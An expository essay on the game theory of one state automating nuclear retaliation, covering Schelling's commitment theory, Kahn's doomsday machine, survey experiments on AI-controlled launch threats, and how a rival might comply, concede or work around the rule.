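# One-sided automation of retaliation and the rival's best response

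## The basic game when only one state automates

A state automates retaliation by deciding in advance which observed acts will trigger which military response, connecting sensors to weapons, and giving up the power to reconsider once the system is running. A threat nobody can call off may be harder to ignore than one a leader would have to carry out in person, with time to think about the consequences. Nuclear strategists were discussing the idea by 1960, and its closest real counterpart is the Soviet system known as Perimeter. Advances in AI have revived the discussion. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that leaders can tie their own hands by delegating a nuclear launch to a computer, which makes their threats more credible, but they expect the risks to put most leaders off.

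A state that automates retaliation to make its threat believable must also consider how its rival will respond to the machine itself. In the basic game, State A puts its retaliation under a fixed rule, while its rival, State B, leaves the decision to humans, at least at first. B may give way, look for a way around the rule, attack before the rule takes effect, or build a rule of its own. Whether A gains by automating first depends on which of these B prefers.

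### Why B may not believe the threat

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) included this difficulty in his definition of a threat in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Someone who makes a threat says that if a certain event occurs, he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do at that point. Retaliation fits this definition well. Its purpose is to prevent an act, and once B has acted there is nothing left to prevent. Striking back may then only provoke B to strike A again.

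Schelling described how this looked to American planners in the 1960s in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*. Nobody doubted that the United States would defend California, but some Frenchmen doubted that it would fire missiles at Russia for the sake of France. If Washington could have bound itself to carry out its threats, and Moscow had understood this, almost any threat would have worked. But the Soviets could always expect the Americans to reconsider and give them what Schelling's children called "one more chance".

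The strategist Herman Kahn, writing in 1960, was harsher. He thought it unwise to threaten mutual destruction over anything short of an attack on one's own country, because an enemy would not believe the threat even if the state meant it, especially if the provocation was ambiguous.

### The two-move tree

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) reduces the problem to a toy game with two moves. B has a coin and decides whether to hand it to A. A then decides whether to set off a nuclear explosion that destroys them both. The game ends with B keeping the coin, A getting it, or both being destroyed.

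| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B hands over the coin | 1 | 0 |
| B keeps the coin and A holds back | 0 | 1 |
| B keeps the coin and A retaliates | −∞ | −∞ |

Game theorists solve such a tree by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working towards the first. If B has kept the coin, A compares a payoff of 0 with annihilation and holds back. B can foresee this, so B's choice is between 1 for keeping the coin and 0 for giving it up. B therefore keeps it, whatever A threatened beforehand.

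Now suppose A attaches the weapon to a device that fires it whenever B keeps the coin, and B knows this. The payoffs are the same as before, and A would still hate the result, but the game tree no longer contains A's last decision. B must choose between a payoff of 0 and annihilation, so it hands over the coin.

A player's *best response* is the choice that leaves it best off, given what the other player has done or will do. When each side's plan is a best response to the other's, the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium, which Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes as the only kind of prediction that all the players could believe at once. The coin game has a Nash equilibrium in which B gives way even without the device. If B expects retaliation, handing over the coin is its best response, and if B hands over the coin, A loses nothing by planning to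 retaliate, because it never has to carry out the plan. The review article *Deterrence theory* (2010) uses a similar game between a challenger and a defender to explain that such an equilibrium rests on a choice the defender would not make if the moment came. Theorists therefore apply a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires a plan to be rational at every point of the tree, including the points that play never reaches. An ordinary threat of mutual ruin fails this test because A would not choose to carry it out, while an automated rule passes because it removes that choice.

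Schelling's description of commitment also covers weaker forms. He observed that to commit oneself is to reduce some of one's own payoffs, visibly and irreversibly. Suppose retaliating would leave A worse off by x than holding back would. If A can attach a penalty p to holding back, such as disgrace at home or the collapse of an alliance, carrying out the threat becomes rational when p is greater than x. A smaller penalty is useless, because B can see that A would accept it rather than retaliate. With nuclear weapons on both sides, x is enormous, and it is hard to think of a political penalty that would exceed it. A machine that leaves A no way of holding back has the same effect as an unlimited penalty.

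The harm A would suffer by carrying out its threat need not weaken that threat. Schelling argued that if B believes A will have no choice but to retaliate, B considers only its own losses. He therefore rejected the view, held by some early game theorists, that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener.

Automation changes B's calculation only where A, left free to choose, would probably not have retaliated. The coin game assumes that A would rather lose the coin than retaliate. The political scientists Zagare and Kilgour, whose "perfect deterrence theory" the 2010 review favours, reject that assumption as a general rule. Some states would rather fight than back down, and their threats are credible without automation.

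### Who leads and who follows

Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game. The *leader* fixes its strategy first, and the *follower* sees that strategy and picks its best response. In the coin game, A is the leader even though B makes the first physical move, because A fixes its reaction before B moves. In Schelling's terms, an ordinary commitment secures the first move, while a threat is a commitment to a strategy for the second move.

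Schelling used the term *strategic move* for any step that influences the other side's choice in the mover's favour by changing what the other side expects the mover to do. The mover restricts its own behaviour so that the other side faces a simple problem whose best answer is also the outcome the mover prefers. Machines are one way to do this, and Schelling also discussed handing the decision to an agent. A business that uses a collection agency makes itself unavailable to hear its debtors' pleas. A government that gives authority to a military commander whose motives are known can make a response credible even if the government itself might have shrunk from it. A machine takes the idea further because it has no interests that B could appeal to.

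Schelling added that a commitment works only by inducing the other player to choose in one's favour, and that the other player remains free to choose something else. The result looks inevitable in the coin game because B has only two options, but a real rival has more.

The follower must also know what the leader has done. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the British "letters of last resort." Each incoming prime minister writes secret instructions to submarine commanders, to be opened if a nuclear strike destroys the government. If the commanders obey, a letter ordering retaliation is in effect a self-executing strategy. But an enemy cannot respond to the particular order in a letter it has not read, so the full leader-and-follower game begins only when the enemy knows what the letter says.

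This kind of knowledge is hard to supply. Schelling remarked that a person can post a signed cheque but cannot prove over the telephone that the signature is genuine. Schwartz and Horowitz see the same problem with launch software, because a state will not show its source code to an enemy who might find a weakness in it, and the state has reason to bluff about having automated if automation brings leverage.

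Their survey evidence on whether automated threats are more believable is mixed. They gave more than 1,000 British citizens and more than 100 members of parliament a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes, and varied at random whether a machine or a human controlled the launch. Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat, but the parliamentarians, on average, did not find it more believable. The scenario also told respondents that the automated system existed, which a real government would have trouble proving.

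### Kahn's doomsday machine

The best-known version of the idea is a thought experiment. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), a magazine extract from his 1960 book, describes a device that could destroy all human life and would cost perhaps $10 billion. It would sit deep underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States, and would go off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil. Apart from coding errors, which Kahn called an important technical consideration, the device looked like the ideal deterrent against direct attack.

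He then extended it to a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry" version, in which the United States would feed the computer information about world affairs and write a criminal code for the Soviet Union. The code would list in detail the acts the Soviet Union must not commit, and any violation would end the world.

Kahn meant all this as a caricature of the view that nuclear war had to be total and automatic, and he rejected the machine. According to a summary of his work by the Hudson Institute, which he helped to found, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. His machine was frightening and inexorable by design. Its great fault was lack of control, because a failure would kill too many people and leave nobody a chance to intervene. He also expected the Soviets to rush to build their own.

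### Defending the status quo and demanding more

Kahn's two machines differ in what the rival must give up to avoid triggering them. With a device that responds to nuclear explosions on American soil, the Soviet Union only has to refrain from an attack it may never have planned. A machine that enforces a criminal code could forbid things the Soviet Union already does or fully intends to do.

Schelling similarly distinguished between deterrence, which keeps an adversary from starting something, and what he called *compellence*, which makes an adversary do something. In his example, a driver can stop another car by parking in its way, which leaves any collision up to the other driver. To make a parked car move, however, a driver has to approach too fast to stop, so that only the parked driver can still avoid the crash.

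In principle, automation could help with that second task, because a rule with a deadline needs no further decision from A. It helps less with the other difficulties Schelling found in compellence. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" leaves open how far and by when. The rival also needs assurance that complying will be worth it. A state that deters shows every day that it will not shoot as long as its rival stays put, but a state that demands a mile of territory has no comparable way to show that it will not ask for a second.

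In practice, some cases can be hard to classify. The Estonian scenario is formally a case of deterrence, since Russia tells NATO not to intervene, but the threat protects a conquest that Russia has just made. Economic models often focus on the challenge itself. In Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2017), a challenge is an irrevocable order to the army to cross the existing boundary and claim more territory. If only one side challenges, the other then concedes or fights.

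The *demand*, D, summarizes much of this for B's decision. It is what B loses by complying with the rule. If A only defends the status quo, D is a gain that B forgoes, and it may be close to zero if B had no plans to change the status quo. If A wants more than the status quo, D is a concession, and it grows with how much A wants.

### The timeline and a running example

The coin game compresses everything into two moves, but a retaliation system takes time to build, and the delay gives B options that the toy tree leaves out. The sequence is as follows:

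1. A starts building the system.
2. B learns of the project.
3. The rule begins to operate. This is the *live date*, and the period between B's discovery and the live date is the *window*.
4. B complies with the rule or defies it.
5. If B defies it, the rule either fires or fails to fire.

An *early strike*, an attack meant to stop the rule from taking effect, must come within the window. B can also use the window to begin its own retaliation rule. If A keeps the project secret until the live date, there is no window, but A must then convince B all at once that the rule exists.

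The following example compares the choices using invented numbers, which have not been calibrated against real forces. Losses are in arbitrary units, and B wants to minimize its expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities.

| B's reply | B's expected loss | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | D | depends on what A demands |
| Defy the live rule | qc | q = 0.5, c = 40 |
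| Strike early | k + (1 − s) × the smaller of D and qc | k = 6, s = 0.5 |
| Automate in reply | m + rc | r = 0.1; m = 3 if copying is cheap, 15 if it is dear |

If B defies the rule, it suffers damage c with probability q, the chance that the rule fires. If the rule does not fire, B loses nothing and keeps what A wanted. The value of q may be below one because the sensors may miss the act, the system may fail, or B may doubt that A has given up control. Schwartz and Horowitz note that automation can influence a rival that is not certain of it. B could also lower q by finding actions that the rule does not register.

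If B strikes early, it loses k whether or not the strike works. With probability s the strike stops the rule and B loses nothing more. With probability 1 − s it fails, the rule goes live, and B complies or defies, whichever leads to the smaller loss.

If B automates in reply, it pays m to build a second system and accepts a probability r that the two systems together cause an accidental war, with the same damage c. The formula leaves out D on the assumption that B's own rule cancels A's leverage and frees B from the demand.

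The example ignores the chance that A's rule fires by mistake while only A has automated, which makes complying look safer than it would be. It also leaves out A's losses, which don't affect what B should do once the rule is live but matter a great deal to whether A should build it.

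## When the rival gives way, and how much it concedes

Once A's rule is live, B compares the certain loss from complying, D, with the expected loss from defying, qc. It gives way when

D ≤ qc

In the running example, q is 0.5 and c is 40, so the limit is 20. If B would lose 8 by meeting A's demand, it complies, because defying the rule means an average loss of 20. If B would lose 25, it defies the rule and takes an even chance of losing 40. At exactly 20, B is indifferent, and game theorists usually assume that it complies.

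Because the limit is the product of q and c, even a very destructive weapon is of little use to A if B doubts that it will go off. If B put the chance of the rule firing at 0.1, it would give up no more than 4. If B had put the chance of retaliation at 0.05 with a human in charge, A could have enforced a demand of no more than 2. Automation that raises q from there to 0.5 raises the limit tenfold with the same weapons. A gains little from the higher limit, however, if D is close to zero, because B would have complied anyway.

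The condition also assumes that B cares only about its average loss. A government might fear the worst outcome more than its probability warrants, and it would then accept a D above 20. It might instead dislike giving way in itself. In *Delegating Destruction*, the source of the survey results mentioned earlier, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out that a state that yields to a demand for change visibly backs down, and that the concession may leave it weaker in the next dispute. If B counts those losses as 5 units, it complies only when what A asks for is worth no more than 15 to it.

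### How much the follower concedes

So far the demand has been fixed, but A can choose how much to ask for. Baliga and Sjöström analyse that choice in a model where two players divide a disputed territory of size 1. Each can issue an irrevocable challenge of the kind described earlier, naming the larger share it claims. If both do, they fight, and each has an even chance of winning the whole territory. If only one does, the other can still concede.

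A lone challenger is in much the same position as A. The model is about soldiers rather than machines, but both commitments lead to conflict unless the other side concedes. One of Baliga and Sjöström's historical examples is the Soviet occupation of Eastern Europe after the Second World War. The Soviet Union could not have withdrawn without a massive loss of reputation, and the West conceded. They also repeat Schelling's story about the Berlin crisis, in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that Berlin was not worth a war to the United States. Asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, Khrushchev said no, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier".

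Suppose A has made its claim and B refuses to concede. A then wins the whole territory with probability σ, and B wins it with probability 1 − σ. B also suffers a cost φ, whoever wins. B will concede territory down to the share η at which it is indifferent between keeping that share in peace and fighting for everything:

u(η) = σu(0) + (1 − σ)u(1) − φ

Here u(x) is the value B places on holding a share x. The left side is the value to B of conceding and keeping η, and the right side is the value it expects from a fight. B concedes if A's claim leaves it with η or more, and fights otherwise. When σ is above one half, the side that moves first has an advantage in the fighting, for instance because its troops are already on the contested ground.

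Baliga and Sjöström assume that each additional slice of territory is worth less than the one before, so losing land lowers utility more than gaining the same amount raises it. The square root function, u(x) = √x, has this property. With this function and σ = 0.6, the right side of the equation becomes 0.4 − φ, and squaring that gives η. The table shows the results when B starts with half the territory.

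| Cost of conflict to B (φ) | Value to B of fighting | Share B insists on keeping (η) | Share B gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first row, with no cost of conflict, is a limiting case, since the model requires some cost. Even there, B gives up about two thirds of what it holds, because it would win a fight only four times in ten and dislikes a gamble between everything and nothing. If B valued land in proportion to its area, it would insist on keeping 0.4 and would give up only 0.1, so most of the concession in the first row comes from B's dislike of risk.

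As φ rises from 0 to 0.2, the share B insists on keeping falls from 0.16 to 0.04. At φ = 0.4, B would rather lose the whole territory than fight. B makes this choice whenever φ is at least (1 − σ)(u(1) − u(0)), the point where the cost of a conflict equals B's expected gain from it. B also concedes more when the challenger's advantage is larger. With φ at 0.1, raising σ from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts the share B insists on keeping from 0.09 to 0.01.

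This is the same comparison as D ≤ qc, except that A now picks the demand, and its best claim is the largest one B will accept. With φ at 0.1, a B that holds half the territory has a utility of about 0.71. Conceding all but 0.09 of the territory would leave B with a utility of 0.30, a loss of 0.41, which is also its expected loss from fighting. A therefore claims 0.91, B concedes it, and A's utility is about 0.95. If A claimed slightly more, B would fight, and A's expected utility would drop to 0.5. Both figures for A leave out its cost of making the challenge, which is the same either way.

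A therefore has a lot to lose by misjudging B. In the model both players know σ and φ, and each is uncertain only about the other's cost of issuing a challenge. Suppose instead that A believes φ is 0.2 when it is really 0.1. A claims 0.96, expecting B to settle for 0.04, but B will accept no less than 0.09, so they fight. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that real states may not know even their own cost of conflict or their own chance of winning. Germany entered the First World War expecting it to be short, and some analysts expected the same of the Iraq War.

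Before any challenge comes, B can also change how much it will concede. Baliga and Sjöström mention missile defence, which lowers φ and so raises the share B insists on keeping. They find that a player who would concede some but not all of the territory always gains by lowering its cost of conflict, because the opponent then has less to win by challenging. Making the territory more valuable to oneself, for example by building settlements on it, is less reliable. When conflict itself would cost little, the main danger in fighting is losing all the land. Settlements make that loss worse, so their owner may become more willing to hand over part of the land to save the rest.

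Bigger concessions also make challenges more tempting. Baliga and Sjöström show that, between otherwise equal players, raising the cost of conflict at first makes conflict more likely, because each player expects the other to concede more. A further increase makes conflict less likely only once the second mover would already concede everything. In the example, this turning point is again a φ of 0.4. These conflicts all occur when both players challenge at once, since a lone challenger asks for exactly what the other will concede. Whether one side's challenge makes the other more or less inclined to challenge depends on σ and φ. This effect matters most when B can automate too.

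Nuclear war would presumably put φ far beyond the turning point. Taken literally, the model then predicts that a lone challenger could demand all of a disputed territory and get it. The record of nuclear threats is very different. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence. Sceptics cite cases such as the Kargil War of 1999, in which Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would persuade India to accept the result, but the attempt failed.

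Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because such threats are very hard to believe. Baliga and Sjöström's challenger doesn't have this problem, because it cannot back down and everyone knows it. In the historical cases, leaders could still change their minds, so the cases are weak evidence about a rule that nobody can call off. They do suggest that threatening a great disaster gains a challenger nothing unless the commitment is also believable.

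### How followers treat leaders in the laboratory

In the model, B accepts any claim that leaves it at least as well off as fighting, however unfair the claim is. Economists have tested this kind of behaviour in laboratory Stackelberg games, in which two firms sell the same product and the price falls as they produce more. The leader chooses its quantity first. If the leader produces a lot, the follower has reason to produce little, because the price would collapse for both firms if it also produced a lot.

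*Stackelberg Beats Cournot* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2001) compared markets of this kind with markets where both firms choose at the same time. *Who acts more like a game theorist?* (Müller and Tan, 2011) used the same market with 324 students at Tilburg University. Some students played alone and others in teams of three that had to agree on a quantity after discussing it by electronic chat. Some played a single round and others played fifteen, with a new randomly chosen opponent each time. They earned money according to their profits.

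The price in this market is 30 minus total output, and each unit costs 6 to make. If the leader produces q<sub>L</sub>, the follower earns most by producing 12 − q<sub>L</sub>/2. A leader that expects this reply should produce 12. The follower then produces 6, and the leader earns twice the follower's profit. If both chose at once, each would produce 8. The table compares these predictions with the averages Müller and Tan observed in the fifteen-round games, excluding the first two rounds.

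| | Leader's quantity | Follower's quantity | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, leader moves first | 12 | 6 | 72 | 36 |
| Prediction, both move at once | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Individuals | 10.4 | 7.8 | 57.6 | 43.3 |
| Teams of three | 8.4 | 8.0 | 60.5 | 59.2 |

Leaders produced less than the theory recommends, and followers cut their output by less than it predicts. The best reply to the average individual leader would have been about 6.8 units, but followers produced about one unit more. Huck and colleagues had found a similar pattern over ten rounds with changing partners, where leaders averaged 10.2 units and followers 8.3. They also found that players who chose simultaneously under random matching settled at the equilibrium, where theory gives each a profit of 64. In Müller and Tan's fifteen-round games, both individual and team leaders earned less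 than 64, so moving first gave them no advantage over the predicted outcome of simultaneous play.

A follower can punish a greedy leader in this game at little loss to itself. If the leader produces 12 and the follower produces 8 instead of 6, the follower's profit falls by 4, from 36 to 32, while the leader's falls by 24, from 72 to 48.

The share of followers who do this is harder to measure. Müller and Tan estimated how many behaved as if they disliked unequal profits, holding back when the leader had been modest and overproducing when the leader had been greedy. In the ordinary fifteen-round games, the estimate was 77 percent for teams and 28 percent for individuals, though the figure for individuals was too imprecise to rule out zero. When followers wrote down in advance their response to every possible quantity, the estimates were 42 percent for teams and 28 percent for individuals.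 Lau and Leung had applied the same method to Huck and colleagues' data and estimated about 40 percent. These figures estimate the share of followers of this type and don't count individual punishments, but they suggest that a leader should expect to meet a punisher fairly often.

Some of those punishers were trying to influence leaders' later choices. Müller and Tan looked at what eighteen individual followers planned to do in the last two rounds. Seven maximized their profit or came close. Two others punished high quantities in round 14 and then switched to the most profitable reply in round 15, when there were no later rounds to influence, and two more did the same less clearly. The remaining seven included some who kept punishing to the end and others whose behaviour did not fit any category.

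The distinction matters for B because a follower who punishes to influence later play has no reason to punish in a confrontation that could be its last. But a government may still treat a demand as the first of several. If B expects A to make more demands, it has a reason to resist that the condition D ≤ qc leaves out, unless D includes those future demands.

Governments also decide in groups, and the evidence on groups is mixed. Müller and Tan review earlier single-round experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Groups in the second role were willing to accept less than individuals were. In Müller and Tan's own single-round games, teams and individuals did not behave significantly differently, although with only nine individual leaders and six leading teams in each version, the experiment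 could have detected only a large difference. Over fifteen rounds, teams rewarded modest leaders more and punished greedy ones harder than individuals did. Müller and Tan explain this by saying that team members who want to educate the leader win the argument in a long game, while those who want the money win it when there is only one round.

The main lesson for A is that a demand close to the limit can easily provoke defiance. In the running example, a follower facing a demand of 19 gains only 1 unit on average by complying, so a little resentment is enough to make it refuse. At a demand of 5, it would take a great deal of resentment.

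### British legislators and an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments are closer in subject to a nuclear crisis than the market game with students, though they measure opinions and not actions. Their Estonian scenario is set in 2030, with Vladimir Putin still leading Russia. He threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft to defend Estonia, one of its members. In one version, Putin keeps the final decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect the missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm that this system is switched on.

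Schwartz and Horowitz put this scenario to three groups. They surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023 and about 1,060 more in February 2024, and each citizen read only one version. For the second survey, they removed the sentences saying outright that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision, because that wording might have exaggerated the difference between the versions. In October 2024, they used the revised wording with 117 members of parliament, who each read both versions in random order. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, then said whether they would support crossing it.

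In the first survey, automation raised citizens' estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. (The figure of over 13 points given earlier comes from Schwartz and Horowitz's article for general readers.) The share who strongly opposed crossing the red line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. The second survey replicated the effect on citizens' estimates. The effect on willingness to cross the line was in the same direction but not statistically significant, so the evidence that automation makes ordinary citizens back down is fairly weak.

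The pattern was reversed among the legislators, whose support for crossing the red line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated. In a group of this size, that is a net change of roughly ten people. Yet on average they estimated the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions.

This result fits poorly with the yielding condition, in which automation makes B give way by raising q. The legislators' estimate of nuclear use, which measures q, hardly changed, yet more of them gave way. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two possible explanations. Legislators may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, and some may have backed down to be safe. Or they may have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from something unprecedented. The first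 explanation means that B cares about more than its average loss. The second means that automation lowers D, because giving way becomes less embarrassing. Neither has been tested, but under either one an automated threat could work on a government that does not find it especially believable.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, includes a comparison that the journal article leaves out. Respondents first read a vaguer threat, in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. The legislators' average answers were as follows.

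| | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Most of the increase in the legislators' opposition came from making the nuclear threat explicit. Moving from the vague warning to an explicit threat under human control raised opposition by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, and automating the threat added a little under 0.2. A state that wants more leverage might get most of it by making its threat explicit, without automating it.

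The last row covers accidental nuclear use when NATO has stayed behind the red line. In the first public survey, automation raised the estimated risk by over 13 points. The legislators' estimates showed no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of accidents might help the threatening state, because a nervous opponent is more likely to back down.

A rule that may fire by mistake even when B complies gives B less reason to comply. If the probability of such a mistake is f, B's expected loss from complying rises from D to D + fc, and B gives way only when D ≤ (q − f)c. With f at 0.1, the limit on D in the running example falls from 20 to 16. The fear of accidents would help A only if B could reduce the danger by giving way, for example because A would then switch the system off.

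### A government facing a real system

To compare both kinds of threat in a strong form, Schwartz and Horowitz assured respondents that the system was running. They left the effect of doubt to later research. If a real government's doubts halved q from 0.5 to 0.25 in the running example, the most it would concede would fall from 20 to 10.

The stakes differ even more. A student who punished a greedy leader lost a few points, and students in the fifteen-round sessions took home €18.51 on average, whereas a government that defies a nuclear rule may lose cities. That risk should make defiance out of resentment much rarer, but the demand would also be far larger than a share of a laboratory market, and no experiment shows whether the higher risk or the larger demand would have more effect. Legislators risked nothing by answering a questionnaire. Some who said they would support intervention might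 hesitate if they had to order it, and some who said they would back down might find this impossible with an ally under occupation.

Each legislator also answered alone and at a single moment. A cabinet would argue about the decision, hear from its intelligence services and its allies, and perhaps have months of warning while A was still building the system. It could make threats of its own or try to negotiate, and it would have to consider what other states would learn from its surrender. Schwartz and Horowitz note that there is no real-world record of states using automated systems for nuclear coercion, which is why they turned to experiments.

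Schwartz and Horowitz mainly asked whether to cross the red line, but in the first survey they also asked about helping Estonia in ways that did not involve missiles or strike aircraft. Support for such help was lower after an explicit nuclear threat than after the vague warning, even though Putin's stated terms did not rule it out.

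## How a rival can work around the rule without giving way

Any automated rule leaves a rival some acts that won't trigger retaliation, as Putin's terms did in the Estonian scenario, because its designers must list the acts that will. A leader who still decides whether to retaliate can treat an unforeseen provocation as a breach, but a fixed rule does nothing until one of the listed acts occurs.

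A cannot easily avoid the problem by being vague. Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining*, advised anyone making a threat to leave as little room as possible for judgement, since both sides can use an unclear limit as an excuse to overlook a breach. A can keep its software secret, but it has to tell B which acts to avoid, which also tells B which acts are safe.

Suppose that A's rule protects a strip of disputed land worth 12 to B. B loses 12 by complying and 20 on average by openly defying the rule, so it would comply if those were its only choices. Any other response is better for B if its expected loss is below 12. Since B would lose 40 if A retaliated, B does better than complying if it can take the whole strip with less than a 30 percent chance of retaliation and little other loss.

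### Taking the land in slices

Schelling was sure that a child invented salami tactics. Told not to go in the water, the child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) defines the method as the repeated use of limited *faits accomplis*, changes made without the other side's consent, each too small to provoke major retaliation. He cites political scientist Dan Altman's finding that, since the First World War, states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat.

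Suppose A's rule fires only if B seizes land worth more than 3 in a single advance. B takes a slice worth 3, waits, and takes another. After four advances it holds the whole strip, worth 12, and the rule has never fired. If the sensors are accurate, B loses only what it expends on the advances, compared with 12 if it complies.

A's leaders can still respond to each slice themselves, but then they face the problem that automation was supposed to solve. In Maass's model, a defender accepts a fait accompli when

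r > v(i + x)

In this formula, r is what the defender, A, gives up by retaliating, v is the chance that retaliation reverses the loss, i is the value of what was just lost, and x is the further losses A expects if it does nothing. If i is 3, v is 0.5 and x is 9, A should be willing to retaliate as long as r is no more than 6. If B persuades A that this slice is the last, x falls to zero and the limit on r falls to 1.5. An expanding state therefore has good reason to present its aims as limited and legitimate. Maass's example is Hitler, who used the principle of national self-determination to justify annexing Austria.

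A could instead change the rule. Schelling suggested penalizing each step rather than waiting for a critical point, as when a donor cuts aid slightly for each small misuse of funds. This works only if the punishment can also be divided into small steps, and he noted that some retaliation comes only in the "large economy size". Nuclear retaliation is an example. A nuclear rule could keep a running total of B's gains and fire once they passed 3, but this requires a common measure for different acts, and it is hard to say how many extended patrols equal one new fortification.

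Lowering the threshold to zero would stop the slicing, but it would also trigger retaliation for some accidents. Schelling pointed out that no country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. Suppose there is an even chance of such an incident, and the rule fires at half of them. The probability f of retaliation by mistake is then 0.25. By the formula in the previous section, B complies only if D is at most (q − f)c, which is now 10. The strip is worth 12, so B would do better to defy the rule openly than to obey it and risk retaliation by mistake.

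### A random threshold

Schelling also suggested that a state that cannot afford a fully reliable tripwire could place an occasional booby trap at random. In the example, each slice would then carry some chance of setting off the rule.

| Chance that a slice triggers retaliation | B's expected loss from trying for all four | Chance of retaliation along the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 7.4 | 19% |
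| 10% | 13.8 | 34% |

At 10 percent, B leaves the strip alone, because taking even one slice and then complying would mean an average loss of 12.1, slightly more than complying from the start. At 5 percent, the trap is too weak to stop B from trying for all four slices, and it adds almost a one-in-five chance of war.

The random rule is also less sensitive to accidents than a threshold of zero. If there is an even chance of one innocent incident, a 10 percent trap puts f at 0.05, and B still complies with demands of up to 18. On a busy border with four innocent incidents, f rises to 0.34 and the limit falls to about 6, so the trap is better suited to a quiet border.

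Automating retaliation can also make A less willing to fight. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a defender deciding whether to fight a conventional war that might turn nuclear by accident, and assumes that more automated launch decisions raise this risk. A higher risk can deter a challenger, but it also makes the defender less willing to fight, which weakens deterrence where it depends on that willingness.

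A simplified version of his model shows both effects. Suppose each side values a slice at 3 and would lose 40 in a nuclear war, and A would win a local fight seven times in ten. A gains by fighting only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 5 percent, while the prospect of a fight deters B only if that chance is above about 2 percent. If fighting carried the same risk as the random trap, setting the trap at 7 percent would be a poor choice, because A's troops would not contest a slice and B would still gain by taking one.

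Maass advises states facing salami tactics to fortify the places at risk and prepare a range of smaller punishments, so that the aggressor has to make the dangerous decision. For A, that means paying for ordinary forces that the automated rule might have seemed to make unnecessary.

### Proxies and borrowed names

B can also try to prevent the act from being attributed to it. Schelling described the "volunteers" whom communist countries sent into trouble spots as an attempt to sneak under the fence instead of climbing over it. The soldiers who entered Ukraine in March 2014 wore no insignia, and Russia at first denied involvement. If a proxy could take the strip with a 20 percent chance of triggering retaliation against B, B's expected loss would be 8, and it would prefer this to complying.

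A *false flag* goes further by making the evidence point to somebody else. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) model this in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, where several potential cyberattackers face one defender. The defender sees an imperfect signal of who attacked. Punishing the guilty party benefits the defender, but punishing an innocent one leaves the defender worse off, so it retaliates against a suspect only when it is sure enough of that suspect's guilt.

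One attacker in the model can imitate the others. Other things being equal, it prefers to imitate those who are more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to mimic. When the defender already traces many attacks to a country, an attack that looks like that country's is less likely to be the imitator's. Suppose the defender correctly traces three attacks to country X and one to country Y, and the imitator adds one of its own. The imitator is responsible for one in four of the attacks that look like X's if it poses as X, but one in two of those that look like Y's if it poses as Y. A defender who suspects imitation is therefore much more likely to punish the imitator for posing as Y. The result is the same if X and Y attack equally often but the defender traces more of X's attacks.

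Baliga and colleagues think this fits the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence carried it out through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a natural suspect because it had already hacked Sony Pictures.

Hiding the source of an attack is of little use against a rule that responds only to missiles, because a missile's path usually shows where it came from. It matters more if the rule also covers sabotage, cyberattacks or unmarked troops, where the first judgment about who is responsible can be badly wrong. In 1998 the US Defense Department initially blamed Iraq for a series of intrusions into military computers that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. The culprits turned out to be two sixteen-year-olds in San Francisco and an eighteen-year-old Israeli, so an automated rule acting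 on the first attribution would have punished the wrong country.

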